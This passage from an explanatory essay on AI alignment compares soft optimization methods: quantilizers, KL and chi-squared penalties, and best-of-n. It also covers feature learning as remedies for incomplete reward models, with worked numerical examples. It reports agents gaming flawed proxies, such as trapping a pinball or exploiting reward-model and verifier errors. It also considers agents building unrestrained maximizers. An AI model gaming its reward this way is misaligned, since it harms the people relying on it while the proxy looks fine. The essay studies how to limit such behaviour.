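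In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) let the robot learn the missing feature, rather than only avoid learning something wrong. When its confidence falls below a threshold, the robot asks the person for a set of short movements, ten in most of the experiments. To teach it about the laptop, the person starts with the arm above the laptop and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable. The robot trains a neural network whose output falls along each movement and adds that output as a new feature with an initial weight of zero. It then uses the push it couldn't explain to adjust the weight, and plans a new route.

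In three tasks, this came closer to the true reward than a standard method that learned everything from complete demonstrations. Twelve people also taught features successfully in a simulator, but they all had technical backgrounds and the researchers told them which features to teach. In real use, the person has to know what is missing and be able to demonstrate it, which would be difficult for something as abstract as comfort. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) also covers teaching each feature in advance. The robot then doesn't have to make a mistake first, but somebody has to think of every feature.

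Andi Peng, Belinda Li and colleagues (2024) replace the human teacher with a language model in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*. The language model suggests features that might explain a person's demonstrations, and a standard learning method gives them weights. The system repeats these steps and can detect and define a missing feature without human help. This seems promising for ordinary human concerns, because language models learn from text that covers far more of them than a robot's designers would list. It is less promising for harms nobody has written about.

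All of these methods can miss an omission if a known feature happens to explain the evidence. In one of the 2020 experiments, participants guided the arm to keep the coffee away from their bodies, but the robot had no feature for this. Its confidence was appropriately low. From a different starting position, however, some routes that avoided the person also avoided the laptop, and the robot became confident that those participants were protecting the laptop.

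Bobu and colleagues expect this to happen more often with richer hypothesis spaces, since one of the many hypotheses will usually fit any given correction fairly well. The robot would then need many varied corrections before it could tell that no single hypothesis fits them all. So enlarging the hypothesis space helps if it brings in the truth, but otherwise it makes it harder to notice that the truth is still missing.

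### Old goals and new concepts

When an agent adds a concept to its model, the meaning of its goal may become unclear. Armstrong calls this *model splintering*. Suppose people train a robot to collect red cubes in a warehouse where every red object is a cube and every cube is red. The robot then finds a red egg. "Collect red things" and "collect cubes" fit its training equally well, but only the first goal includes the egg.

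Armstrong describes a model as a set of features, a set of environments where the model applies, and probabilities that connect the features. A refined model can distinguish situations that the old one treated as the same. The reward splinters if different natural ways of extending it to the refined model give different answers. Many new features don't splinter the reward. For example, if the robot learns that the red cubes contain palladium, its goal stays clear as long as every red cube contains it.

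Armstrong suggests that an agent should check for splintering and, when it finds some, become more cautious or ask people what they want. Finding splintering gives the agent a reason to be cautious at that moment. An agent with a universal prior has no such reason. When AIXI moves from classical to quantum physics, it shifts probability between programs as it does after any observation, and its algorithm doesn't treat the change as special.

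It is less clear that an agent could detect splintering reliably. Any reward can be extended in endless strange ways, such as counting every red object except one, so a test for splintering depends on which extensions count as natural. A commenter pointed out that an agent can also go wrong without refining its model at all. A classifier that has seen only black cats and white dogs may call a white cat a dog. Comparing the new case with the training data could reveal the problem only if the classifier's features include shape as well as color.

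### Before the damage

How much a late alarm matters depends on whether the agent can recover. Suppose the maximizer with the 1,000 plans chooses one every day. On the first day it picks plan 1,000, gets −190 and notices the harm. It then switches to plan 999 and gets 9.99 a day. A quantilizer that picks from the top 100 plans and never learns averages 7.505 a day. The maximizer's total overtakes the quantilizer's expected total on day 81, so novelty detection is the better remedy if the agent will be working for years and can survive the first day.

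With an alarm like WorldCloner's, which waits for two failures in a row, the maximizer takes the lead on day 161. Waiting for the second failure helps prevent false alarms, but here it adds 200 to the loss. If the first harm is permanent, such as the loss of the agent or of the people it works for, the maximizer never catches up.

An alarm can come in time if a sign of trouble appears before the harm. In Bobu's studies, people could push the robot's arm away from the laptop before any coffee spilled because they understood a risk that was missing from the robot's model. If nobody understands a plan well enough to interrupt it, the agent would need a warning in its own observations. It may not get one, because a plan can go exactly as predicted until it does harm.

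Some harms never show up in the observations. If nobody measures what plan 1,000 damages, the agent receives the proxy reward of 10 that it predicted every day, so nothing indicates that its model is wrong, even though the true value is −190 a day. The quantilizer doesn't detect the harm either, but it still averages a true value of 7.505 a day because it chooses plan 1,000 only one day in a hundred.

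## What does optimizing less hard guarantee when the model is incomplete?

A quantilizer limits the damage from plan 1,000 without having any hypothesis about it, and the short argument for this also applies to every other hidden harm. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilizers in 2016. MIRI's announcement of the proposal, *New paper*, gives the example of an AI system meant to reduce cancer rates. A maximizer might do this by giving people some other fatal illness. People almost never do such a thing, so a quantilizer whose trusted baseline consists of human actions would be unlikely to do it either.

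### The quantilizer's bound

Let D(*a*) be the probability of action *a* under the trusted baseline, and let *q* be a fraction between 0 and 1. Rank the actions by proxy reward and go down the list until their baseline probabilities add up to *q*. The quantilizer picks each of these actions with probability

Q(*a*) = D(*a*)/*q*

and never picks a lower-ranked one. (An action that straddles the cutoff gets whatever probability is left.) When *q* is 1, the agent simply imitates the baseline. As *q* shrinks towards 0, the agent becomes a maximizer, restricted to actions that the baseline sometimes takes.

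Now let *h*(*a*) be the hidden harm of each action, which is never negative, and suppose it averages at most *k* under the baseline. The quantilizer makes no action more than 1/*q* times as likely as before, so its average hidden harm is

Σ Q(*a*) · *h*(*a*) ≤ Σ (D(*a*)/*q*) · *h*(*a*) ≤ *k*/*q*.

The proof doesn't require anyone to describe the harm, give it a probability or say which actions cause it, because the inequality holds for every harm that averages at most *k*, including harms nobody has thought of.

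For the 1,000 plans, *k* is 0.2. With *q* = 0.1, the bound is 2, so the top 100 plans give the earlier figure of 9.505 − 2 = 7.505. With *q* = 0.01, the agent picks from the top ten and gets 9.955 − 20 = −10.045. The harm equals the bound in both cases because the harmful plan is in the top group. The quantilizer does better than the baseline's 4.805 only if *q* is above 0.04. The bound alone therefore doesn't make a quantilizer safe, because the limit it derives from a known level of harm can still allow terrible harm.

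The designer also has to know *k*. A record of ordinary behavior can help even if nobody understands what causes the harm, but rare harms may be missing from the record. Someone would have to check about 3,000 randomly chosen plans and find them all harmless to be 95 percent confident that harm occurs less than once in a thousand plans. Even then, turning that frequency into *k* requires an assumption about how bad the harm could be.

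### Why no other rule has a better worst case

Taylor proved that no rule for choosing actions has a higher average proxy reward than a quantilizer with the same worst-case average harm. Carey (2019) sets out the proof in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* Suppose a rule raises one action's probability by a factor of 50 and no other action's by more. In the worst case, all the harm comes from that action, so the average harm rises from *k* to 50*k*. A quantilizer with *q* = 1/50 has the same worst case, and its average proxy reward is at least as high because it gives the top-ranked actions as much probability as a factor of 50 allows.

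Suppose an agent picks plan 1,000 five percent of the time and otherwise picks at random from the other 999 plans. Its average proxy reward is 5.25 and its worst-case hidden harm is 10. A quantilizer that picks from the top 20 plans has the same worst case, but its average proxy reward is 9.905.

If a rule ever takes an action that the baseline never takes, the harm it could do has no limit. Carey points out that this affects many methods that look cautious. An agent might maximize a weighted sum of its proxy reward and its similarity to human behavior, but still choose the same action every time. If it is setting a dial that can take any value, the baseline gives each exact value a probability of zero, so the harm at the chosen value could be unlimited without affecting the baseline's average harm. This worst case is rather pessimistic, since nearby settings of a dial usually do similar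 amounts of harm.

### When the omissions can also be good

The bound of *k*/*q* assumes that the proxy never understates true value. Carey dropped that assumption, so the hidden effect of an action can be a benefit or a harm. The designer knows only that this effect averages no worse than −*k* under the baseline, and large hidden benefits can mask large hidden harms in that average.

The table applies Carey's theorems to the 1,000 plans, with *k* still at 0.2. Each entry is the average true value that a rule guarantees in the worst case.

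| Possible hidden effects | Maximizer | Quantilizer, *q* = 0.1 | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms of any size, no benefits | −190 | 7.505 | 4.805 |
| Harms of any size, benefits up to 1 | −1,189 | −1.495 | 4.805 |
| Harms up to 3, benefits of any size | 7 | 6.505 | 4.805 |
| Harms and benefits of any size | No guarantee | No guarantee | 4.805 |

In the second row, the worst case is that 999 plans each have a hidden benefit of 1 and plan 1,000 causes a harm of 1,199. These average −0.2 under the baseline. The quantilizer picks the harmful plan ten times as often but gains no more from the hidden benefits. A much softer quantilizer can still beat imitation, since picking from the top 490 plans guarantees about 6.1.

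If harms have a limit but benefits don't, Carey proves that no intermediate rule can guarantee more than the better of plain maximization and plain imitation. Maximization is better here because no harm can exceed 3. If the limit were above 5.195, imitation would be better. If neither harms nor benefits have a limit, any departure from the baseline could be disastrous, because the agent must take some action more often than the baseline does and another less often. The first action might do huge harm that, under the baseline, was offset by a huge benefit from the second.

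The assumption that a model omits only harmful effects seems most reasonable for narrow tasks with short-term effects, where the designers have listed the benefits they want and may have forgotten some of the costs. MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results. Over a long enough period, almost any action might have such results, since even a phone call can change whom somebody marries.

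### Three early experiments

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a deliberately flawed proxy reward. In the first, a car had to reach a finish line as quickly as possible, but the proxy rewarded it for being far to the right. In the second, a one-legged robot had to hop forward, but the proxy rewarded it for leaning forward at the ankle. In the third, a pinball game, the designer wanted a high score but didn't want the agent to trap the ball between two bumpers, where it scores points indefinitely. The baselines were recordings of people playing: 901 for the car, 3,835 for the robot and 380 for pinball. Each quantilizer learned to imitate only the recordings with the highest proxy rewards.

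The maximizers exploited the flaw in every task. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball. The quantilizers got more true reward than the maximizers in all three tasks, even though only the pinball task met the conditions for a guarantee.

The results against plain imitation were much less impressive. In the robot task, a quantilizer that learned from the top 1 percent of the recordings did substantially better than an imitator, but quantilizers that learned from larger fractions were hardly better than the imitator. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. The best results came in the robot task, although Carey had expected them in pinball.

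The agents had only samples from the baseline, not the baseline itself, and they learned to imitate the selected recordings imperfectly, which may partly explain the gap between theory and practice. The top 1 percent of 380 pinball recordings is about four games, which is very little to learn from. These were small experiments with 2019 methods, and they are stronger evidence that optimizing less hard can beat unrestrained maximization than that it can beat copying people.

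### Corrupted rewards

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) is relevant to the choice between the two remedies because it compares a quantilizer with an agent that reasons about errors in its reward. In the paper's model, an agent moves between states and observes a reward between 0 and 1 in each. Some states are corrupt, meaning that the observed reward differs from the true one. For example, a household robot might find that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it the maximum observed reward.

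Without assumptions about the corruption, no agent is guaranteed to do well. For each possible world there is another in which the agent observes the same rewards but the true rewards are reversed, so the robot cannot learn from observation whether the shower or baking cakes is good. Everitt and colleagues therefore assume that only a few states can be corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that high rewards are common. They measure *regret*, the true reward per step that an agent loses in the long run compared with one that knows the truth.

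They then consider a Bayesian agent that treats observed rewards only as evidence and maximizes expected true reward. It gives every world in the class some probability, so its hypothesis space contains the truth. Its worst-case regret can still be 1 − 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of states that might be corrupt. With 1,000 such states, it can lose 99.9 percent of the available reward.

In the proof, the agent looks at every state and then settles on the one that seems best. The class contains another world with the same observations, in which that state is corrupt and nearly worthless while a different state has a true reward of 1. The agent behaves the same way in both worlds, and no later observation can correct it.

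A quantilizer instead picks at random from all the states with an observed reward of at least δ. Suppose at most *m* of the *n* states are corrupt. By assumption, at least (1 − δ)*n* states pass the threshold, so the chance of picking a corrupt one is at most *m*/((1 − δ)*n*). The best threshold is δ = 1 − √(*m*/*n*), which limits regret to

1 − (1 − √(*m*/*n*))².

If one state in a thousand is corrupt, the agent picks from about the top 3 percent of states, and its regret is at most about 0.06.

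This is strong evidence that enlarging the hypothesis space doesn't always beat optimizing less hard in the worst case, even when the enlarged space contains the truth. The Bayesian agent still can't be beaten on average over its own prior. Everitt and colleagues also exclude priors so even that no state ever looks best, and an agent with such a prior could choose at random, as a quantilizer does.

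The Bayesian agent recovers if it can cross-check its rewards. It can do this if it can learn about each state's reward from more than 2*m* states, for instance by asking a person in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful. At most *m* of those reports can be wrong, so a majority vote gives the true reward. The agent's regret per step then falls to zero, below the quantilizer's 0.06. Which remedy is better here depends on whether more data is available.

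In a small test, Everitt and colleagues put agents on a grid with one corrupt tile and one, two or four good tiles worth 0.9 each. Q-learning, a standard learner, spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile and averaged a true reward of about 0.03 or less. With four good tiles, quantilizers averaged between 0.67 and 0.77. With only one, the quantilizer with the theoretically recommended threshold averaged 0.05, because high rewards were no longer common.

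### Many decisions in a row

The bound of *k*/*q* applies to a single choice. If an agent quantilizes each of several decisions separately and the harms add up, the total is still at most 1/*q* times the baseline's. That limit may not hold for harms that come from a combination of decisions.

Suppose a doctor treats patients who have two conditions and picks one of ten drugs for each condition. The highest-ranked drug for the first condition is dangerous when combined with the highest-ranked drug for the second. A baseline that picks each drug at random gives patients this combination one time in a hundred. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 that handles the conditions separately picks the top drug for each, so patients get the combination every time. This makes the dangerous combination 100 times as likely as under the baseline, rather than 10 times, and with ten decisions the factor could be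 ten billion.

The agent could instead rank all 100 pairs and pick from the top ten, which brings the factor back to 10. But then the whole sequence of decisions shares one allowance. If a total factor of 10 is spread evenly over ten decisions, each gets a factor of only about 1.26, so the agent can do little more than avoid the worst fifth of its options at each step.

Everitt and colleagues describe another problem with ranking whole policies. If an agent can reach one corrupt state by many routes, most of its high-scoring policies may pass through that state, in which case picking among them at random gives very little protection. Their more general quantilizer spreads its choice over policies that get their rewards from different states. It has a weaker bound, and finding it requires evaluating every possible policy, so they present it as a theoretical design.

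### The KL penalty

Developers who train language models usually soften optimization with a KL penalty instead. They use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model learns to predict which outputs people prefer, and the language model then trains to produce outputs with high predicted scores. If P is the new policy and D is the baseline (here the model before this training),

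KL = Σ P(*a*) · ln(P(*a*)/D(*a*)),

measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. The agent maximizes its average proxy reward minus β times this divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty. Alternatively, the designer can set a budget that the divergence must not exceed.

A policy that always chooses an action with baseline probability 1/1,000 has a KL divergence from the baseline of ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. A quantilizer's divergence is ln(1/*q*), which is about 2.3 nats for *q* = 0.1 and 4.6 for *q* = 0.01.

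The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each action's baseline probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. It therefore favors the top of the ranking, while a quantilizer treats everything above the cutoff alike. For the 1,000 plans, setting β to about 0.37 gives the same KL divergence from the baseline, 2.3 nats, as the quantilizer with *q* = 0.1. The KL policy has a slightly higher average proxy reward, 9.64 instead of 9.505. But it picks plan 1,000 about 2.7 percent of the time, so its average true value is about 4.27, which is worse than the baseline. Even with the best β, its average true value is about 7.2, compared with 8.005 for the best quantilizer.

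*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a study of training models on automatically checked answers, points out that a KL penalty limits how far a policy moves but not in which direction. The chance that the model exploits an error stays small only if it was small under the baseline and the divergence is small. If an event has a baseline probability of 1/1,000, then in the worst case a KL budget of 2.3 nats lets that probability rise to 43 percent, while a quantilizer with the same divergence keeps it to at most 1 percent. Even a budget of 0.1 nats allows about 3.7 percent.

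### Errors with heavy tails

A KL limit can fail completely if extreme proxy rewards are not rare enough. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding *t* falls more slowly than any exponential as *t* grows. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the baseline's proxy rewards are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the baseline.

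An agent can raise its average reward while staying close to the baseline by very occasionally seeking enormous rewards. Suppose the chance of a reward above *t* is 1/*t*³ under the baseline, and the agent raises it to 10/*t*. This adds at least about 10 to the average. The KL divergence from the baseline is about 0.15 nats when *t* is 1,000 and about 0.0003 nats when *t* is a million. If the baseline chance were e^(−*t*) instead, the divergence would be about 10 nats in both cases.

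If the enormous rewards are errors and true value is light-tailed, a policy with almost no divergence is worth about as much as the baseline. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic", although in their model the optimization achieves almost nothing rather than doing damage. If hidden harm is itself heavy-tailed, the same theorem allows a policy with almost no divergence to do unlimited harm on average. A quantilizer's average harm would still be at most *k*/*q*, because that bound depends only on the baseline's average harm.

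A quantilizer may still achieve little. Kwa and colleagues also study an agent that picks at random from everything above a proxy threshold. Raising the threshold amounts to shrinking a quantilizer's *q*. If the errors are independent of true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value falls back to the baseline's as the threshold rises, because nearly all the top-ranked actions are there due to their errors.

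The result is better if errors are light-tailed and independent of true value. True value then grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens, provided it has no upper bound. Independence is a demanding condition, though. Suppose only mediocre outputs, with true values between −1 and 1, have errors, and those errors average zero. If the errors are large enough, almost all the highest proxy rewards go to mediocre outputs, however hard the agent optimizes.

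Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two reward models. They scored 30,000 random strings with each model, and used one of them to score 16,000 strings written by a chat model. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, with one ambiguous case. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. Producing the highest-scoring string just 1 percent of the time would have required a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raised the average reward by only about 0.02.

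So this particular failure probably wasn't affecting those models. But other researchers had found that true quality eventually drops when a policy moves too far from its baseline. Kwa and colleagues think this probably happens because errors and true value aren't independent. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

Limiting the reward to a fixed range would prevent the heavy-tail problem, but it can create a new error in the proxy. A trading agent whose reward is limited this way would have no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

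### Stricter penalties

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between new and old probabilities, so a huge ratio on a rare action may add little to it. The *chi-squared divergence* averages the squared ratio under the baseline and subtracts 1, so huge ratios increase it much more. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 has a chi-squared divergence of 9. Any policy whose chi-squared divergence is no higher than that picks plan 1,000 at most 9.6 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent under the equivalent KL limit.

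Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, study a whole family of such measures, the Rényi divergences. Each has an order. Order 1 is KL, order 2 is a version of chi-squared, and infinite order is the logarithm of the largest ratio, which is exactly what a quantilizer limits. They show that for an order α above 1, the best policy gives no probability to actions below some reward threshold *t*, and multiplies the baseline probability of the others by a quantity proportional to

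(reward − *t*)^(1/(α − 1)).

At order 2, the weight increases linearly above the threshold. As the order grows, the exponent approaches zero and the weights level out, until every action above the threshold gets the same multiple. This limit is a quantilizer, so the two ways of softening belong to one family, with KL at the lenient end.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a limit of any order above 1 keeps the average proxy reward finite for a broad class of heavy tails, though not for power laws such as 1/*t*³. This rules out unlimited exploitation of the proxy, but doesn't guarantee that true value improves. They also trained a small language model with rewards made heavy-tailed by raising the proxy scores to powers as high as ten, and judged the results with a stronger reward model. Under a KL penalty, the proxy reward kept rising while the stronger model's scores rose and then collapsed.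 Under higher-order penalties, the two moved together more closely.

A common method called best-of-*n* has a similar cap. The model produces *n* outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, so no output becomes more than *n* times as likely as before, and the average hidden harm is at most *nk*. With the 1,000 plans, the best of ten has an average true value of about 7.1, slightly less than the quantilizer with the same cap. Here too, limiting harm also limits the possible gain. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) notes a bound under which true reward can improve on the baseline by no more than the square root of the KL divergence.

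Chi-squared limits also cover a case that defeated the quantilizer, in which hidden effects can be good or bad and have no maximum size. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) includes the inequality that makes this possible:

|average error under the new policy| ≤ √(1 + chi-squared) × √(mean squared error under the baseline).

Squaring stops benefits and harms from canceling out, so a small mean squared error means large errors of either kind are rare. The limit can be loose. The mean squared harm of the 1,000 plans is 40, so for the quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 the inequality limits the average harm to 20, but the actual average is 2.

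Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, assume that the proxy and the true reward are correlated under the baseline. For example, average speed is a good proxy for short commutes as long as people drive normally. Using a chi-squared penalty, they prove a lower limit on how much the true reward improves, and a stronger correlation allows a weaker penalty. The penalty compares the states an agent reaches as well as its actions, because a few slightly unusual actions can lead to entirely new states. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on this by training a policy to perform well under the worst true reward that has a given correlation with the proxy.

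The correlation has the same role as *k* had for the quantilizer, and it is just as hard to measure when harm is rare. The single harmful plan lowers the correlation between proxy reward and true value to about 0.37 across all 1,000 plans. A designer who checked 100 plans at random would probably miss that plan and find a perfect correlation, which would seem to justify using no penalty.

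## Are the degree of softness and the choice of baseline arbitrary?

The designer of a soft optimizer has to choose a trusted baseline and decide how far the agent may depart from it, by setting a quantilizer's *q* or the weight of a penalty. The agent's model doesn't determine either choice. Demski and Garrabrant ask where trusted distributions come from, how to estimate their average error, and how much risk is acceptable. They also worry that adjusting *q* will seem to improve performance until the agent fails, possibly without warning.

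With the 1,000 plans, narrowing the choice from the top 200 to the top ten raises the average proxy reward from 9.005 to 9.955 but lowers the average true value from 8.005 to −10.045. A designer who sees only the proxy reward would think the change was an improvement.

### The same *q* with different baselines

We can tell very little from *q* about how soft an agent is unless we also know the baseline. Suppose the baseline picks a plan by writing a random computer program, where each extra bit of length halves the program's probability. A program that searches through every possible plan and carries out the one with the highest proxy reward could be short. If it takes 20 bits, its baseline probability is about one in a million. A quantilizer with *q* set to that probability would be a maximizer, because this program would fill the whole top fraction and the quantilizer would run it every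 time.

More generally, a quantilizer with this baseline and a *q* of 2^(−*n*) does about as well as a maximizer whose output can be at most *n* bits long. An AI system limited to 20 bits of output could still start a very powerful search.

The 1,000 plans have the same problem on a smaller scale. If "the last plan" has a three-bit description, a baseline of short programs picks plan 1,000 one time in eight. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 then picks it every time and gets −190. The bound of *k*/*q* on average hidden harm still holds, but *k* is now 200/8 = 25, so the bound is 250, which is too high to be useful.

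Making every plan equally likely doesn't solve this, because someone still has to decide what counts as one plan. Suppose a designer adds 249 trivial variations on plan 1,000, all with the same proxy reward and the same harm. The list now has 1,249 plans, and versions of plan 1,000 fill the top fifth. The average for a quantilizer with *q* = 0.2 falls from 8.005 to −190.

These examples suggest that a baseline should come from what people actually do, because how often people take an action doesn't depend on how anyone describes or lists it. The examples don't refute the quantilizer's guarantee, since nobody had a reason to trust either baseline.

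### Borrowing a baseline from people

Nobody can write down the distribution of ordinary human actions, so Adam Jermyn (2022), in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, considers training a generative model on those actions. For example, a designer could train a language model on human text and then prompt it to explain how a good person would carry out a task. The model might still imitate someone who mistakenly believes they are good.

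To turn this into a quantilizer, the designer draws many answers and keeps one of the best. Jermyn sees a danger in this because better answers are also less typical. The best of many answers about biology might imitate a biologist more capable than anyone alive, or a deceptive AI posing as one. The method also takes a lot of computing power. Drawing 1,000 answers corresponds to a *q* of about 0.001, or 10 bits of selection, and Jermyn suspects that a larger model would be a better use of that power. One commenter thought this trade-off mattered less than whether the training data were safe.

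A human baseline still involves choices about the data, the prompt and the model, and each can change *k*. There is some reason to expect *k* to be small, though. In *When to use quantilization*, Carey (2019) points out that people who write a reward function may forget some possible failures but shouldn't forget the ones they often cause themselves. This seems right for mistakes that people notice, but less convincing for slow or scattered harms, which people can cause every day without anyone measuring them.

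### Soft agents that build hard ones

Demski and Garrabrant also object that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself or builds other agents. This objection would apply even if the baseline and *q* were right.

*Mild optimization*, a wiki page, explains the worry using a satisficer, an agent that accepts any plan above some threshold. Suppose a satisficer accepts any plan with at least a 95 percent chance of painting one car pink. A plan to build a maximizer that will almost certainly paint the car also meets this threshold, so the satisficer may well choose it. *Mild optimization* is more favorable to quantilizers, on the grounds that they avoid steering towards outcomes that would otherwise be very unlikely. For the same reason, a quantilizer would also fall short of very good long-run outcomes if those are unlikely as things stand.

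Building a maximizer is an action like any other, so the bound limits a quantilizer to doing it at most 1/*q* times as often as the baseline. If people would do it in one case in a million, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 does it in at most one case in 100,000. But if the baseline comes from AI engineers who build a powerful optimizer for 5 percent of their tasks, the quantilizer might build one for half of its tasks. The designer's estimate of *k* also has to include everything those optimizers go on to do, which would be very hard to estimate. The objection is therefore too strong as a general claim, but it is serious for an agent that does AI research.

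### Working out the best *q*

The best reply to the charge of arbitrariness is that *q* follows from *k*. For the 1,000 plans, a quantilizer guarantees an average true value of

10.005 − 5*q* − *k*/*q*.

The first two terms give the average proxy reward of the top fraction *q*, and the last gives the largest hidden harm the agent can do on average. A smaller *q* raises both the proxy reward and the possible harm. The guarantee is highest when 5*q* = *k*/*q*, or *q* = √(*k*/5). With *k* = 0.2, the best *q* is 0.2 and the guaranteed value is 8.005.

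The calculation answers one of Demski and Garrabrant's questions. It sets the acceptable level of risk at an average hidden harm of at most *k*/*q* = 1, so the designer doesn't have to choose one. Once the designer chooses a baseline, *k* is the only unknown.

The designer may also be wrong about *k*. The table shows what happens if *k* is really 0.2 but the designer uses another value to set *q*.

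| Designer's estimate of *k* | Resulting *q* | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.02 | −0.095 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 7.505 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 8.005 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 7.505 |
| 20 | 1 | 4.805 |

An estimate that is four times too high or too low lowers performance by only 0.5. A designer who is unsure should guess high, because much larger errors do more harm when the estimate is too low. An estimate 100 times too high makes the agent imitate the baseline, while one 100 times too low makes it do worse than the baseline by 4.9.

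In *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, Jeremy Gillen (2023) also derives *q* instead of picking it by hand. Gillen sets *q* using a bound on how well the proxy generalizes, so the agent optimizes less in unfamiliar situations, where designers know less about what is valuable.

### The adversary behind the quantilizer

The figure of 8.005 is also the solution to a game. The agent decides how to choose a plan, and an adversary then spreads hidden harm over the plans in whatever way hurts the agent most. The adversary's only restriction is that the harm may average at most 0.2 under the baseline.

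The adversary's best strategy is to give each of the top 200 plans a harm equal to its proxy reward minus 8.005, and the other plans no harm. The harms range from 0.005 for plan 801 to 1.995 for plan 1,000, and average 1 over the top 200 plans, or 0.2 over all 1,000. Each of the top 200 plans is then worth exactly 8.005 and no other plan is worth more than 8, so no agent can average more than 8.005. The quantilizer with *q* = 0.2 averages at least that much against any strategy the adversary could use.

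We can also read the adversary's strategy as the beliefs of a maximizer that is certain exactly one plan does a harm of 200. It gives plan 1,000 a 0.9975 percent probability of being the harmful one, and the probability falls slightly with each plan below that, to 0.0025 percent for plan 801. These probabilities add up to 100 percent, and they lower each plan's expected value by as much as the adversary's harms do.

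So softening is closely related to enlarging the hypothesis space. The soft optimizer behaves as if it had considered every possible pattern of harm that averages 0.2, even though nobody listed any of them. This supports the reproduction claim that a maximizer with a suitable prior could match whatever softening gains. It supports the claim better than Wald's theorem did, because the value of *k* determines both *q* and the prior, so nobody had to pick *q* first and work backwards to a prior.

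But the best plans are exactly tied, as they were under the earlier prior, so the maximizer might still pick plan 1,000 every time. A tiny change in its beliefs could also break the tie in that plan's favor. If it gave plan 1,000 a probability of 0.99 percent instead of 0.9975 percent, the plan's expected value would be 8.02, the highest on the list.

Randomizing turns the beliefs into a guarantee, just as tossing a coin helps a driver whose enemy has mined one of two roads. The quantilizer's guarantee holds even if the adversary's beliefs are wrong. It picks plan 1,000 one time in 200, so it still averages 8.005 when all the harm is in that plan.

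An agent that knew how the proxy's errors were distributed would not need to randomize, because it could calculate the best plan and choose it every time. But small mistakes about the distribution can change which plan appears best. Planning against an adversary can make sense even though hidden harm usually isn't malicious, because ranking plans by proxy reward selects for errors in the proxy. This can have much the same effect as an enemy putting the harm where the agent will look.

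### What a KL penalty protects against

*Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) shows that penalizing departures from a baseline is also equivalent to optimizing against an adversary. The choice of penalty determines what this adversary can do.

Let β be the weight of a KL penalty, D(*a*) the baseline probability of action *a*, and Δ(*a*) the amount by which the adversary lowers that action's reward. The adversary can use any changes for which

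Σ D(*a*) · e^(Δ(*a*)/β) ≤ 1.

The adversary may lower some rewards, but it has to raise others to compensate. For every set of changes that the formula allows, the agent's average altered reward is at least its average proxy reward minus β times its KL divergence from the baseline. The worst changes are Δ(*a*) = β · ln(P(*a*)/D(*a*)), where P is the agent's policy and D is the baseline. The adversary therefore lowers the reward most for the actions whose probability the agent has raised by the largest factor over the baseline.

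If the agent has the best policy under the penalty, these changes make all its actions equally good, just as the top 200 plans were equally good for the maximizer. With β at 0.37, the setting that gave a KL divergence of 2.3 nats in the previous section, all 1,000 plans end up with a reward of about 8.79. The adversary lowers the reward of plan 1,000 by about 1.21 and raises that of plan 1 by about 8.78.

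This explains why the KL penalty protected the agent so poorly from plan 1,000. Under the formula, the adversary can lower that plan's reward by at most β · ln 1,000, or about 2.6, however much it raises the other rewards, but the plan's hidden harm is 200. To cover that, β would have to be at least 29, and the agent would then hardly improve on the baseline, with an average proxy reward of about 5.3.

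Brekelmans and colleagues illustrate the adversary with a small grid where an agent earns 5 for collecting a pill and loses 1 for stepping in water. In the square next to the pill, the adversary lowers the reward for moving to the pill and raises the rewards for moving up or down towards the water. A strong penalty prepares the agent for large changes like these but makes it wander more and earn less. With a weak penalty, the agent goes almost straight to the pill.

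They also stress that the same policy can correspond to different adversaries, depending on the type and strength of the penalty. So nobody can tell from a soft agent's behavior alone which harms its designers have protected it against. This is a good reason for designers to derive the penalty from the harms they want to prevent, although developers often tune β until the results look good instead.

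### Quantilizing a long course of action

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI safety researcher, extended the quantilizer's game to Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves through a series of states. The adversary attaches a hidden penalty to each state, and the penalty may average at most *k* under the baseline policy. A *quantilal* policy is one with the best guaranteed result. It maximizes

average reward − *k* × (largest visit ratio),

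where the visit ratio compares how often the agent and the baseline are in a given state. (Later visits count for less.) For a single choice among plans, the largest ratio is 1/*q*, which gives the earlier formula.

In general, an agent can't just pick from the top fraction of states, because it may have to pass through bad states to reach good ones. Kosoy's *Computing an exact quantilal policy* shows that solving a linear program still finds the best policy efficiently. The proof relies on each of the adversary's basic strategies putting the entire penalty on one state, and on all its other strategies being mixtures of these. For the 1,000 plans, a basic strategy puts a harm of 0.2/0.001 = 200 on a single plan. The original example is therefore one of the cases the guarantee was designed for.

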